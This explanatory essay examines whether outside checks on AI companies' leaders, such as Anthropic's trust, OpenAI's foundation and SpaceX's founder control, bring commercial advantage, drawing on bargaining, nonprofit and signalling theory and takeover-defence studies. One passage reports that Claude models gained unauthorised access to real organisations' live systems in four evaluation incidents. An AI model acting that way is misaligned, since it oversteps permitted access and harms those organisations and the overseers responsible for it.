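# Do independent boards and binding commitments give AI companies a competitive advantage?

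## What the claim says and which companies it concerns

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company and who can stop them. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can replace them. Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have departed from this pattern, either to strengthen a founder's control or to limit it. SpaceX, the rocket maker that owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, told investors that nobody can remove Musk from its top posts without his consent (Wang and Binnie, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets a body of outside trustees choose most of its directors. A charitable foundation appoints the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

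A company has checked governance if people other than its founders and executives can block or reverse their major decisions, or if it has made binding commitments it cannot easily drop. A company is under founder control if one founder, or a small group of founders, holds enough votes to make decisions without anyone else's support.

Under the definition of checked governance, a check must be able to block or reverse a decision. An adviser who can only warn a chief executive, or an auditor who can only publish a critical report, can do neither. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) use a similar standard in *Who Can Say No?*. They count a person as having control over a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its time) only if that person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the decision, and has something to lose by not doing so.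 Published commitments need a similar test, because a safety policy does little to constrain executives if they can rewrite it next month.

The handicap claim is that checked governance makes an AI company slower or weaker than founder-controlled competitors. The competing advantage claim is that it helps the company commercially more than it hurts. Both compare a company's performance with how the same company would perform under different rules, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing Anthropic's sales with xAI's does not settle the question, because the companies also differ in their products, staff and customers. A better product is the obvious confounder, meaning another cause that could explain a success credited to governance.

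### The handicap claim

A founder who holds most of the votes can approve a training run or an acquisition the same day, while a chief executive who answers to independent directors has to brief them, wait for their decision and sometimes accept a refusal. The delay matters little in a slow industry, but it may be a serious disadvantage in frontier AI, where rivals release stronger models every few months. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour more checks, acknowledge that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

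Anthropic has told investors something similar. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that its prospectus warned of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* cited a related warning, that the company could delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of its public purpose. These warnings alone are weak evidence, since lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus. But Anthropic has also given up business by choosing not to develop image and video generators, which it described as commercially attractive, and according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

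Vetoes have drawbacks even when nobody uses them. If a chief executive's decisions can be reversed, a partner has to consider whether a deal will hold, and managers may drop a bold plan rather than defend it to sceptical outsiders. Anthropic accepted a version of this argument when it introduced its trust in 2023. It phased in the trustees' powers over several years, partly on the hypothesis that a young company "can often function best with streamlined governance".

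In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors and staff forced his return within days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* described the firing as likely to sink a valuation of more than $80 billion. It also reported that investors and clients kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, that weekend whether the same thing could happen there, and that he told them it could not. An Anthropic spokesperson was more specific in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, saying that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President". The episode is awkward for the claim of a competitive advantage, because these clients saw outside power over the chief executive as a risk, and Anthropic reassured them by explaining how limited its own trust's power was.

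The last cost is financial. In late 2024, when a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, the company raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless it converted to a more conventional form, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, an article from The Conversation. OpenAI agreed on the conversion with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility that some investors would value Anthropic's shares less because of its legal duty to weigh the public interest.

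It is unclear how much of OpenAI's trouble came from governance. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without a seat on the nonprofit's board. Investors may have objected mainly to the old structure's cap on their profits, which the conversion removed while the foundation kept control of the board.

Defenders of founder control also argue that founders make larger and longer bets when their position is secure. SpaceX described Musk in its prospectus as a driving force behind its growth. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reported that he had wanted more votes at Tesla, his car company, before he would feel comfortable building up its AI work, because he feared a takeover by activist investors. In the same discussion, Musk accepted a limit on founder control, asking for "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

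Founder control has drawbacks too, and efforts to preserve it can slow fundraising. Meta, the owner of Facebook, planned a new class of non-voting shares so that it could raise capital for AI without diluting the votes of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Shareholders sued. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reported in November 2026 that Meta would not issue the shares before a trial that begins in April 2027, a delay that also holds up a planned $60 billion share sale.

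### The reply, and who makes it

Advocates of the advantage claim can concede every drawback above. They argue that an AI company depends on people who have reason to distrust it, and that limits on its leaders make it easier for those people to deal with it. Such limits rely on what economists call a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because whoever made it either cannot break it or would lose by breaking it.

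The claimed advantage has four parts. Businesses and government agencies would be more willing to give sensitive work to a supplier whose leaders cannot change course on a whim. Regulators and lawmakers would be more receptive to such a company. Researchers who worry about the dangers of AI would prefer to work there, perhaps for less pay than a rival offers. The company would also have a stronger position in negotiations with investors, partners and rivals, because its stated limits would actually bind it.

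The best-known statement of the case comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its co-founders. In a December 2025 interview with Fortune, summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argued that the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, since enterprises want models that they can easily control and understand. This is plausible, but it is a claim about Anthropic's product, not about who can overrule Amodei. A company controlled entirely by one founder could build equally controllable models and sell them to the same customers, so his argument could be right even if independent boards and binding commitments give companies no competitive advantage.

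Anthropic's other statements have a similar gap. When it introduced the trust, Anthropic called public benefit and commercial success "often strongly synergistic", but most of its reasons were about why public benefit depends on commercial success: safety research needs frontier models, which need money, and a company without commercial weight cannot set an example to its industry. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, give the same account of the founders' beliefs in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Neither text explains why a board with veto power would bring commercial success. The prospectus comes a little closer by listing among the company's core advantages a culture in which capability and safety reinforce each other, but that claim is about culture rather than a board's veto power.

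The argument for checks themselves comes from outside the companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for every consequential decision, with a record of who challenged it and whether anyone could still have stopped it. They write that surgeons who sign consent forms, pilots who sign checklists and auditors who sign accounts are trusted because they sign, and that signing doesn't slow them down. A company with such a record could deploy quickly because it could defend each decision.

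The analogy is weak in one respect, because surgeons and pilots compete with others who have to sign the same forms, whereas an AI company that binds itself alone competes with companies that have not. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who argue most directly that checks earn trust, address this partly by asking for little at first. A company that publishes who holds which powers reveals nothing about its technology and does not have to slow down. They think binding measures, such as an outside supervisor who can halt a training run, should be part of a contract among the laboratories and later of law, because a company that adopted them alone would be at a disadvantage.

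### Reputation, practice and structure

Much of the confusion over the advantage claim comes from conflating a company's reputation for safety among outsiders, the safety practices its staff follow, and a structure that lets someone overrule its management. These often occur together, but a company can have any one of them without the others.

Reputation is the easiest to find. In November 2025, Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* called Anthropic "widely viewed as a safer, more research-focused alternative" to its competitors and tied that view to the principles behind its models. A customer can share this view without having heard of the trust. The view also doesn't guarantee good practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic later searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually identified four incidents in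 which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, is an example of practice. The company gave access only to a limited group of users, which sacrificed sales for the sake of safety. The decision would have had the same effect whether or not any outsider could have forced it, and founder-controlled companies are free to make such decisions too. Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee also belongs under practice. The evaluators can look and warn, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that they cannot stop anything.

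OpenAI's foundation has the formal power to choose the directors who oversee Altman, a hold on the board at least as strong as anything at Anthropic. Yet few people would name OpenAI first if asked which AI company is the most cautious. The scholar whose article Mint carried found that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025, when plaintiffs were suing it over alleged psychological manipulation and wrongful death. The deletion proves little about how OpenAI's engineers work, and the lawsuits are only allegations.

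A governance structure, such as a committee, can also exist without influencing anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on institutional theory, which observes that organisations adopt procedures that make them look legitimate and then carry on as before. They would treat a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as unproven.

Much of the evidence people offer for the advantage claim therefore supports something else. If buyers say they choose Claude because it seems safe, that shows the value of a reputation, just as a costly failure prevented by careful testing shows the value of a practice. Evidence for the advantage claim would show that a customer, official, employee or investor acted differently because somebody could overrule the management, or at least because they believed somebody could. Evidence that the structure led to the reputation or the practice would also help, such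 as proof that the trust made Anthropic more careful than its founders would have been anyway.

### Who can overrule whom

Four legal devices recur in the AI companies' arrangements, and they differ a good deal in strength.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm both have this form. The directors decide how to weigh the interests, and, as Anthropic explained, the form does not make them accountable to anyone except the shareholders. They may put safety before profit, but the form gives no outsider the power to make them do so.

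Supervoting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones. SpaceX's Class B shares have ten votes each and its Class A shares have one, so a person who owns one Class B share for every ten Class A shares held by others has as many votes as all of them together. Founders use such shares to keep running a company after selling most of it.

Under nonprofit control, a charity with no owners of its own appoints the directors of a business. The right to appoint them doesn't depend on the size of a shareholder's stake. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, but only the foundation appoints the board.

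Independent directors are board members who do not work for the company and have no substantial business with it. In July 2026 OpenAI named two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). A founder with a majority of the votes can usually replace even directors who are independent in this sense. Investors suing Meta allege that its board approved new shares for Mark Zuckerberg under undue pressure from him (Mint, *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*).

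The table sets out the position of five companies in December 2026.

| Company | Who can overrule the chief executive | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, most of whose members the trust elects; on general shareholder votes, the seven co-founders acting by majority | Directors can dismiss the chief executive and trustees can replace most directors; the founders' single share carries 50.1% of general votes |
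| OpenAI | The board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Directors can dismiss the chief executive; the foundation chooses the directors |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Nobody without Musk's consent | Only Class B holders can remove him, and he holds about 94% of Class B |
| Meta | The board on paper; in effect nobody, while Zuckerberg keeps his votes | He has about 61% of the votes and can replace directors; shareholders can sue |
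| Google | The board, and behind it the founders | Founders' supervoting shares; shareholders can sue |

SpaceX comes closest to pure founder control. Even in companies with supervoting shares, the board normally keeps the formal right to dismiss the chief executive, and a founder who objects has to replace the board. SpaceX's provision departs from this, and Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that it "is not common". SpaceX has also made it harder for shareholders to sue. Texas law allows it to bar suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3 percent of the stock, and its own rules send disputes to arbitration, which prevents class actions. Meta's shareholders can still sue in Delaware, and the halted share plan shows that this right has some value.

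Google fits neither definition neatly. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, took supervoting shares before the company went public, but in 2019 Page handed the chief executive's job to Sundar Pichai, a hired manager. Founders who are not chief executive can act as a check on the person who is, but they are hardly independent.

Anthropic is the most mixed of the five, and the advantage claim relies on it more than on any other company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The same document describes a single Class F share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. That percentage is fixed, so new shares cannot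 dilute it as they dilute Zuckerberg's votes at Meta, which is why he needed a non-voting class. Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes on how to use the Class F share, so his co-founders could outvote him. If the seven cannot agree, the share votes in proportion to the other shareholders' votes.

The trust's position is weaker than its board majority suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Because of the trust's hold on the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from the ordinary safeguard of an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used the exemption to seat its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

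The founders' majority is also new. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) compared the seven drafts of the prospectus and found no founder share in the first. Anthropic planned to issue this share, known as Class F, immediately before its stock-market listing, which *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) dates to 19 November 2026. Anthropic therefore won nearly all of its present customers, staff and private investors after the trust was set up but before the Class F share was issued. If governance helped to win them, it was the earlier version, which had stronger checks.

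## Why limiting one's own freedom could pay

The claim that independent boards and binding commitments give AI companies a competitive advantage rests on five premises. All five must be true of any AI company, and all five must have been true of Anthropic if the stronger checks of its early years helped it win business.

1. The check binds. When the company's leaders want to do something it forbids, they have to give way. This is false if they override, rewrite or abolish the check the first time it costs them something they badly want.
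2. Outsiders can tell that it binds. This is false if customers, officials and job applicants cannot distinguish a working veto from one that exists only on paper.
3. Outsiders reward it. This is false if buyers who understand the check still choose on price and performance alone, and researchers who understand it still take the higher salary.
4. The reward exceeds the cost. This is false if the extra revenue, easier recruitment and better terms come to less than the company loses through delay, abandoned business and dearer capital.
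5. Rivals cannot get the same reward more cheaply. This is false if a founder-controlled company can win the same customers on the same terms with a certificate, a warranty or a good record.

The claim requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole claim about a one in three chance. The answer may also differ by audience, since a researcher deciding where to work for the next ten years may read a company's charter closely, while a purchasing manager may never open it.

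Economists and legal scholars worked out most of the reasoning behind these premises decades ago, with house sales, nursing homes and job applicants in mind.

### Gaining by giving up options

Having fewer options can be worth money in a negotiation. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he refuses to go higher, because the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with somebody else that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it.

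A board can bind a negotiator as the bet does. In another version of the example, the buyer is an agent whose directors have authorised him to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Schelling made the same point about American negotiators, who can hold a position more firmly when Congress has fixed it by law and will not reconvene in time to change it. By this reasoning, a chief executive with an independent board can truthfully tell a partner that he lacks the authority to make a concession, whereas everyone knows that a founder with most of the votes could agree on the spot.

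The examples come largely from wage disputes and diplomacy. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations and kept seeing his ideas at work there. His evidence is a practitioner's testimony rather than a measurement, and he conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator has limited his own options on purpose.

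The tactic works only if the other side sees and understands the commitment, which is otherwise only a "needless surrender of flexibility". Whoever holds the commitment must also be hard to win over. In Schelling's example, the seller could find the man who took the bet and pay him a modest sum to cancel it. Trustees whom investors can pressure have the same weakness. Loopholes also weaken a commitment, because an opponent can argue that a word in it is ambiguous and that giving way would be consistent with it. For threats, Schelling thought it essential to leave as little room for discretion as possible. A safety policy that lets executives judge whether their own safeguards are adequate leaves them a great deal of discretion.

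Even a perfect commitment is risky, because if both sides bind themselves to positions that do not overlap, neither can move and both lose the deal.

The claimed advantage mostly concerns promises rather than hard bargaining. An AI company wants customers to believe that it will honour its terms even if breaking them becomes profitable. Schelling gives the example of a corporation's "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or to do business with anyone it might harm.

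Some promises are hard to enforce because nobody can observe whether they were kept. Schelling proposed tying the bargain to something visible, as when a firm pays a salesman by his sales because it cannot measure his effort. Customers cannot observe how carefully an AI company handles their data, but they can find out who elects its directors. That helps only if the choice of directors affects how the company handles the data.

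### Buyers who cannot enforce quality

A nonprofit cannot distribute its profits to the people who control it. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, used this fact in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) to explain why some buyers prefer nonprofits. When buyers cannot judge what they are getting, or cannot write a contract that secures it, a profit-seeking firm can charge for good work and deliver poor work, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A nonprofit's managers gain less from cheating customers, so customers have more reason to trust them.

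*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns the argument into a small mathematical model. In this version, buyers may know that they received poor quality but be unable to prove it in court, like parents whose school has hired worse teachers than they paid for. An AI company's customer would be in a similar position if it suspected that the company had trained a model on the customer's confidential files.

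The model has three dates. First the founder decides whether the firm will be for-profit or nonprofit. Then he sells one unit of the product and collects the price, P. Only after that does he choose its quality, and no court can verify his choice. Buyers anticipate this, so the price depends on the quality they expect:

P = z − m(T − e)

Here T is a benchmark of high quality, e is the quality buyers expect, m is how much they value each unit of quality, and z is what they would pay for a product that met the benchmark.

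Providing quality q costs the founder c(q) in cash, and each further unit costs more than the one before. For every unit by which quality falls short of the benchmark, he loses b in reputation or peace of mind. A for-profit founder keeps whatever cash is left, so he raises quality until the cost of another unit equals the loss it prevents, c′(q) = b.

A nonprofit founder cannot take any surplus home as cash. He has to spend it on perks such as better offices or shorter hours, and a dollar's worth of these is worth only d to him, where d is less than 1. He therefore gains less from skimping on quality than a for-profit founder would, but dislikes doing it just as much. He chooses a higher quality, Q, at which c′(Q) = b/d. If a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to him, he keeps improving the product until the last unit of quality costs twice the most a for-profit founder would spend on it.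 Buyers foresee the better quality and pay m(Q − q) more.

A selfish founder would choose the nonprofit form if

(b + m)(Q − q) − [c(Q) − c(q)] > (1 − d)[P − c(Q)]

where P is now the nonprofit's price. The left side is what a for-profit founder would gain if he could somehow promise the nonprofit's quality, namely the higher price and the lighter conscience, minus the extra cost of production. The right side is what the founder gives up by taking his surplus as perquisites instead of cash.

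The nonprofit form is worth choosing only if buyers care enough about the quality they cannot enforce. (The published proposition states this condition backwards, but its proof and the discussion after it state it correctly.) The form also becomes less attractive as the business becomes more profitable, because the founder has more profit to give up. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. This is a problem for the claim that binding commitments give AI companies an advantage, since the leading companies expect enormous profits and their founders would have a great deal to give up.

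The result also depends on the founder minding skimping at least a little. If b were zero, neither kind of founder would have a reason to deliver good quality, and the nonprofit form would reassure nobody. The founder must also be unable to collect the higher price and then convert the firm into a for-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made this hard enough for the commitment to be "pretty credible", though they acknowledged some abuses.

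Anthropic and the other AI companies differ from the firm in the model because a public benefit corporation can pay its owners as much as it likes. An outside veto doesn't weaken its founders' incentive to seek profit, so the model supports limits on what founders can earn more directly than limits on what they can decide. Glaeser and Shleifer come closest to addressing outside checks when they observe that nonprofits typically choose directors who cannot enjoy the perquisites or do not want them, which adds to the buyers' protection. Financially disinterested trustees fit that description, but they protect a buyer only if they notice the skimping and act on it, whereas a founder with weaker incentives has less reason to skimp.

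Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, pointed out that a nonprofit's board is the only check on its managers and rarely answers to anyone outside the organization. He expected many nonprofits to come to resemble workers' cooperatives, restrained mainly by competition. Customers have little reason to pay a company more for having a board if that board ends up serving the staff.

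Legal scholars have also criticized contract-failure theory itself. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argued that the theory explains why donors trust nonprofits but not why paying customers do, and that nonprofits serving customers solve a different problem. This objection is serious for AI companies because they depend on customers rather than donations. Glaeser and Shleifer came close to conceding it, since they thought that the need for donations was probably the most important reason for choosing the nonprofit form, and that reputation and competition protect buyers well enough for most goods.

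*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, went further and argued that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It argued that the theory is wrong to compare what a nonprofit manager gains by cheating with what a for-profit manager gains. This objection has some force, because a manager who gains little by cheating may still cheat if he also loses little when caught.

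### Signals that a careless company cannot afford

A check that doesn't change how a company behaves could still help buyers if only trustworthy companies adopted it. The check would then be a signal, which is a choice that reveals what the company was already like. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when this can work.

Spence imagined an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. A productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Schooling makes nobody more productive in this example, but each unit of it costs productive workers 0.5 in money and effort and costs the others 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least t units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

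An unproductive worker who gets the schooling ends up with 2 − t, which is less than the 1 he would get without it if t is more than 1, while a productive worker ends up with 2 − t/2, which is more than 1 if t is less than 2. When t is between 1 and 2, then, only productive workers get the schooling, and the employer's belief that schooling indicates productivity is correct. At t = 1.5, for instance, a productive worker who gets the schooling ends up with 1.25, but an unproductive one would end up with only 0.5.

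If schooling cost everybody the same, both groups would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. A signal distinguishes good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more, which Spence called the critical assumption.

Published principles don't show that an AI company is careful, because a careless one can post them just as easily. An outside veto is better evidence, because it burdens a company that meant to do what the veto forbids much more than one that never did. But some burdens of outside checks, such as slower decisions and the board's own expenses, fall on careful and careless companies alike, so they don't help tell the two apart.

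CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied a similar distinction to AI policy. Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be damaging to break, such as a pledge to test models. Sunk costs are ones the sender accepts from the start, such as those of licensing and registration. A veto is mostly a way of tying hands, while a large compliance department is mostly a sunk cost.

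Signalling can also leave trustworthy firms worse off than if no signal existed. Suppose that one worker in five is unproductive. If the employer in Spence's example couldn't use schooling as a signal, he would pay everyone the average, 1.8, which is more than the 1.25 that productive workers keep after the cost of schooling when t is 1.5. Once the signal exists, a productive worker has to get the schooling anyway, because he would otherwise be paid 1. Similarly, an AI company could need an independent board to win cautious customers, yet have made more money when nobody asked for one.

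People may also not interpret costly signals as the theory assumes. In three controlled experiments reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016), participants randomly assigned stronger resolve were more likely to pay a cost to show it, but the people they were trying to impress did not back down as the signalers expected. The experiments concerned a question from international politics and tested sunk costs, not vetoes. Still, they suggest that a company's sacrifice may impress customers less than its founders expect.

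### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a business buys a year of service from an AI lab and will lose 60 if the lab breaks its terms, for instance by exposing confidential data. The business puts the chance of that at 30 percent if the lab has no outside check and 10 percent if it has one. Its expected loss is therefore 18 without the check (30 percent of 60) and 6 with it, so it would pay up to 12 more for service from a lab with the check. If the check costs the lab 8 per contract, the lab could gain up to 4.

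If the buyer doubts the check and thinks it lowers the chance only to 25 percent, its expected loss falls from 18 to 15. It will then pay at most 3 for the check, and the lab loses 5.

| What the buyer believes about the check | Chance of a breach, in its view | Most it would pay for the check | Lab's result after a cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works well | 10% | 12 | Gains 4 |
| It just justifies its cost | about 16.7% | 8 | Breaks even |
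| It works a little | 25% | 3 | Loses 5 |
| It does nothing, or the buyer has never heard of it | 30% | 0 | Loses 8 |

The check may be equally effective in every row. Only the buyer's belief changes, so a good check that outsiders cannot recognise restricts the company without giving it a competitive advantage.

The lab gains 4 only if it can charge the full 12. If the two sides split that benefit equally, the lab collects 6 and loses 2, even though the buyer fully trusts the check. The figure of 8 per contract also combines two kinds of cost. A board's salaries and paperwork cost about the same for ten customers as for ten thousand, so a large lab pays less for them per contract. When the board blocks a product, the loss grows with the number of customers who would have bought it.

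Labs also have an incentive to fake the check. A lab whose check existed only on paper would collect the same 12 if customers believed it worked, and would spend almost nothing on it. That lab would earn more than an honest one until a breach exposed it, so buyers have good reason to ask for proof.

### Audits, third parties and trusted founders

A buyer who fears a breach can protect itself without caring who sits on the lab's board. It can rely on an outside audit, which a founder-controlled rival could also commission right away. Suppose that in the invented example an audit would cost the lab 3 per contract and lower the buyer's estimate of the risk from 30 to 12 percent. The buyer would pay up to 10.8 for that, leaving the lab up to 7.8 better off. Adding a board veto would lower the estimate only to 10 percent, which would be worth 1.2 to the buyer and still cost the lab 8.

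Compensation has a similar effect. If the buyer received 45 after a breach, under the contract or from an insurer, it would have only 15 at risk, and the check would be worth 3 to it instead of 12. Whoever pays the compensation would gain the other 9, because a breach would be less likely. But if the lab pays, its leaders have a strong reason to keep their word even without independent directors.

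Advocates of checks can reply that these substitutes cover less than they seem to. An auditor examines a company's past conduct, which may not reassure a customer worried about a future change of strategy or an acquisition. A contract covers only what the parties thought of when they signed it, and money cannot make a leaked secret confidential again. SIOE, a scholarly society for institutional economics, also notes in its account of the Glaeser-Shleifer model that an organisation with less reason to cheat can save its customers some of the expense of checking up on it.

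Audits do not remove the need for trust, because somebody has to trust the auditor. Glaeser and Shleifer discussed the diamond trade, in which sellers are ordinary businesses and buyers rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America. The institute is a nonprofit, presumably in part to assure buyers that sellers cannot easily corrupt it. The restraint applies to the certifier while the sellers still seek profit, which is roughly the arrangement a founder-controlled AI company would hope for.

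Harm to third parties is a harder problem for the advantage claim. Suppose a breach would also cost people outside the contract 300. The check then prevents 72 of expected harm (20 percent of 360), but the buyer still pays no more than 12 because it counts only its own loss of 60. If the check cost 20, society would gain far more than that, but the lab would lose money. In the Glaeser-Shleifer model, this is the case in which m is close to zero and for-profit firms take the market. Checks meant to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI are mainly of this kind, since most of the people at risk will never sign a contract with the company.

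Customers may still pay for some of this protection indirectly. A business that could face lawsuits or public anger over harm done with its supplier's model stands to lose more than 60. A government may buy on behalf of the people at risk, and some researchers may accept lower pay to work where such harm is less likely. Each of these effects would have to be large enough to matter, and none follows from the theory of why buyers protect themselves.

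People may also trust a founder whose power is unchecked. Spence studied job applicants because they enter the market too seldom to build a reputation, and he treated reputation as the alternative to signaling for sellers who return often. AI companies sell every day, so they could build a reputation. Schelling described how two parties can build trust by starting with small bargains, in which neither risks much and each learns that the other values the relationship. Glaeser and Shleifer remarked that Mother Teresa could presumably have convinced everyone of the quality of her care even if she had run a for-profit firm. A founder-controlled company may have the clearer reputation, because everybody knows who made its promises and no new board majority can go back on them.

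However, reputation works as a pledge only if a breach would become known and would destroy future business worth more than the breach would bring in. The founder must also stay in charge and keep caring about that future business. These conditions probably hold for routine contracts, where a founder with a long horizon has little to gain by cheating. They are least likely to hold when one decision, such as releasing a far stronger model before testing is finished, is worth more than years of ordinary business. Outsiders would benefit most from a veto in exactly those cases, because that is when the founder has the most to gain from acting without one.

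## What studies of other industries found

Whether customers reward a company for limiting its own freedom is an empirical question, and the closest evidence comes from research on takeover defences. These are charter provisions, board actions and state laws that make it more expensive to buy a company against its management's wishes. Under a classified board, for example, only some directors stand for election each year, so a hostile buyer cannot replace them all at once. A poison pill lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a bidder's stake passes a set level, which dilutes that stake and can make the purchase prohibitively expensive.

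### Takeover defences and the customers they reassure

Critics see takeover defences mainly as a way for managers to keep their jobs. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2015), in *The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses*, proposed that they also help a company keep its promises. A manufacturer that designs its product around one supplier's component will suffer if a new owner changes the supplier's strategy. If the supplier is hard to take over, this risk is smaller, so the manufacturer has more reason to invest in the relationship.

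"The Bonding Hypothesis of Takeover Defenses" tested whether takeover defences help a company commit to its business partners, using American companies at their initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. Companies with important business relationships to protect went public with more defences, and the relationships lasted longer where the defences were stronger. Big customers seem to have gained too. Their share prices reacted more favourably to a supplier's IPO if the supplier had adopted defences, which suggests that investors thought the commitment was worth something to the customer.

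Product quality confounds this evidence because companies choose their own takeover defences. A supplier with an excellent product can attract large customers and also persuade investors to accept terms that a weaker company could not get. *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study which found that companies with more innovation and better managers before their IPO went public with stronger defences.

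Johnson and his co-authors tried to get around this problem by predicting a company's defences from its location and the characteristics of its law firm. If some lawyers habitually write more defences into charters than others, part of the difference in defences between companies is unrelated to the companies' quality. The method fails if better companies also pick different lawyers. Bebchuk, the Harvard professor who commented on SpaceX's rules for removing Musk, has listed several other reasons why companies might go public with defences, including conflicts of interest between early shareholders and their lawyers, and public investors who don't look at charters closely enough to mark the shares down.

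State laws offer a better test, because most companies did not choose them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that let a company's board refuse transactions a hostile buyer would need to repay the money it borrowed for its bid. Cen, Dasgupta and Sen, in *Discipline or Disruption?*, used these laws to compare protected and unprotected companies. Each state's law applied to companies incorporated there, many of which operated elsewhere, so the comparison could account for local economic conditions and industry.

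One study compared suppliers with and without principal customers after the passage of laws that made takeovers harder. It defined principal customers as corporate customers that account for at least 10 percent of sales or otherwise matter greatly to the business. Return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points at suppliers without such customers, presumably because managers had less to fear from a takeover. For suppliers with principal customers, the commitment created by the laws brought an offsetting benefit of 1.1 points, and the net change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The benefit was larger for suppliers that spent heavily on research or made durable goods, whose customers are likely to find them hardest to replace.

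One of their tests comes unusually close to measuring a competitive advantage. It compared pairs of direct competitors that supplied the same principal customer, where a new law protected only one of them. Over the next three years, the protected supplier's sales growth and return on assets rose relative to its industry, while its competitor's fell. There were few such pairs, so the result is suggestive at best. Because the state provided the protection, a company that voluntarily adopts a costly commitment may get a different response.

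The laws were also imperfect experiments. In *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, a survey of the field, Karpoff and Wittry (2023) note that most states let companies opt out and that boards could usually waive the protection. Some large companies had lobbied for the laws, although Cen and colleagues reply that the suppliers in their sample were mostly too small to have done so. Legal scholars have made the more basic objection that other defences may add little, because nearly every American company can adopt a poison pill at any time without asking its shareholders.

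Other studies in the survey found that takeover defences destroy value. Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe examined shareholder proposals that narrowly won or missed a majority, many of them to remove a defence. Winning a majority led to a significant rise in the share price. Karpoff and Wittry conclude that decades of research have not settled whether defences help or hurt shareholders on average, and they think the answer depends on the company. In *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms*, Fich, Harford and Yore (2024) similarly distinguish companies whose managers may use protection to take life easy from companies whose business partners need reassurance.

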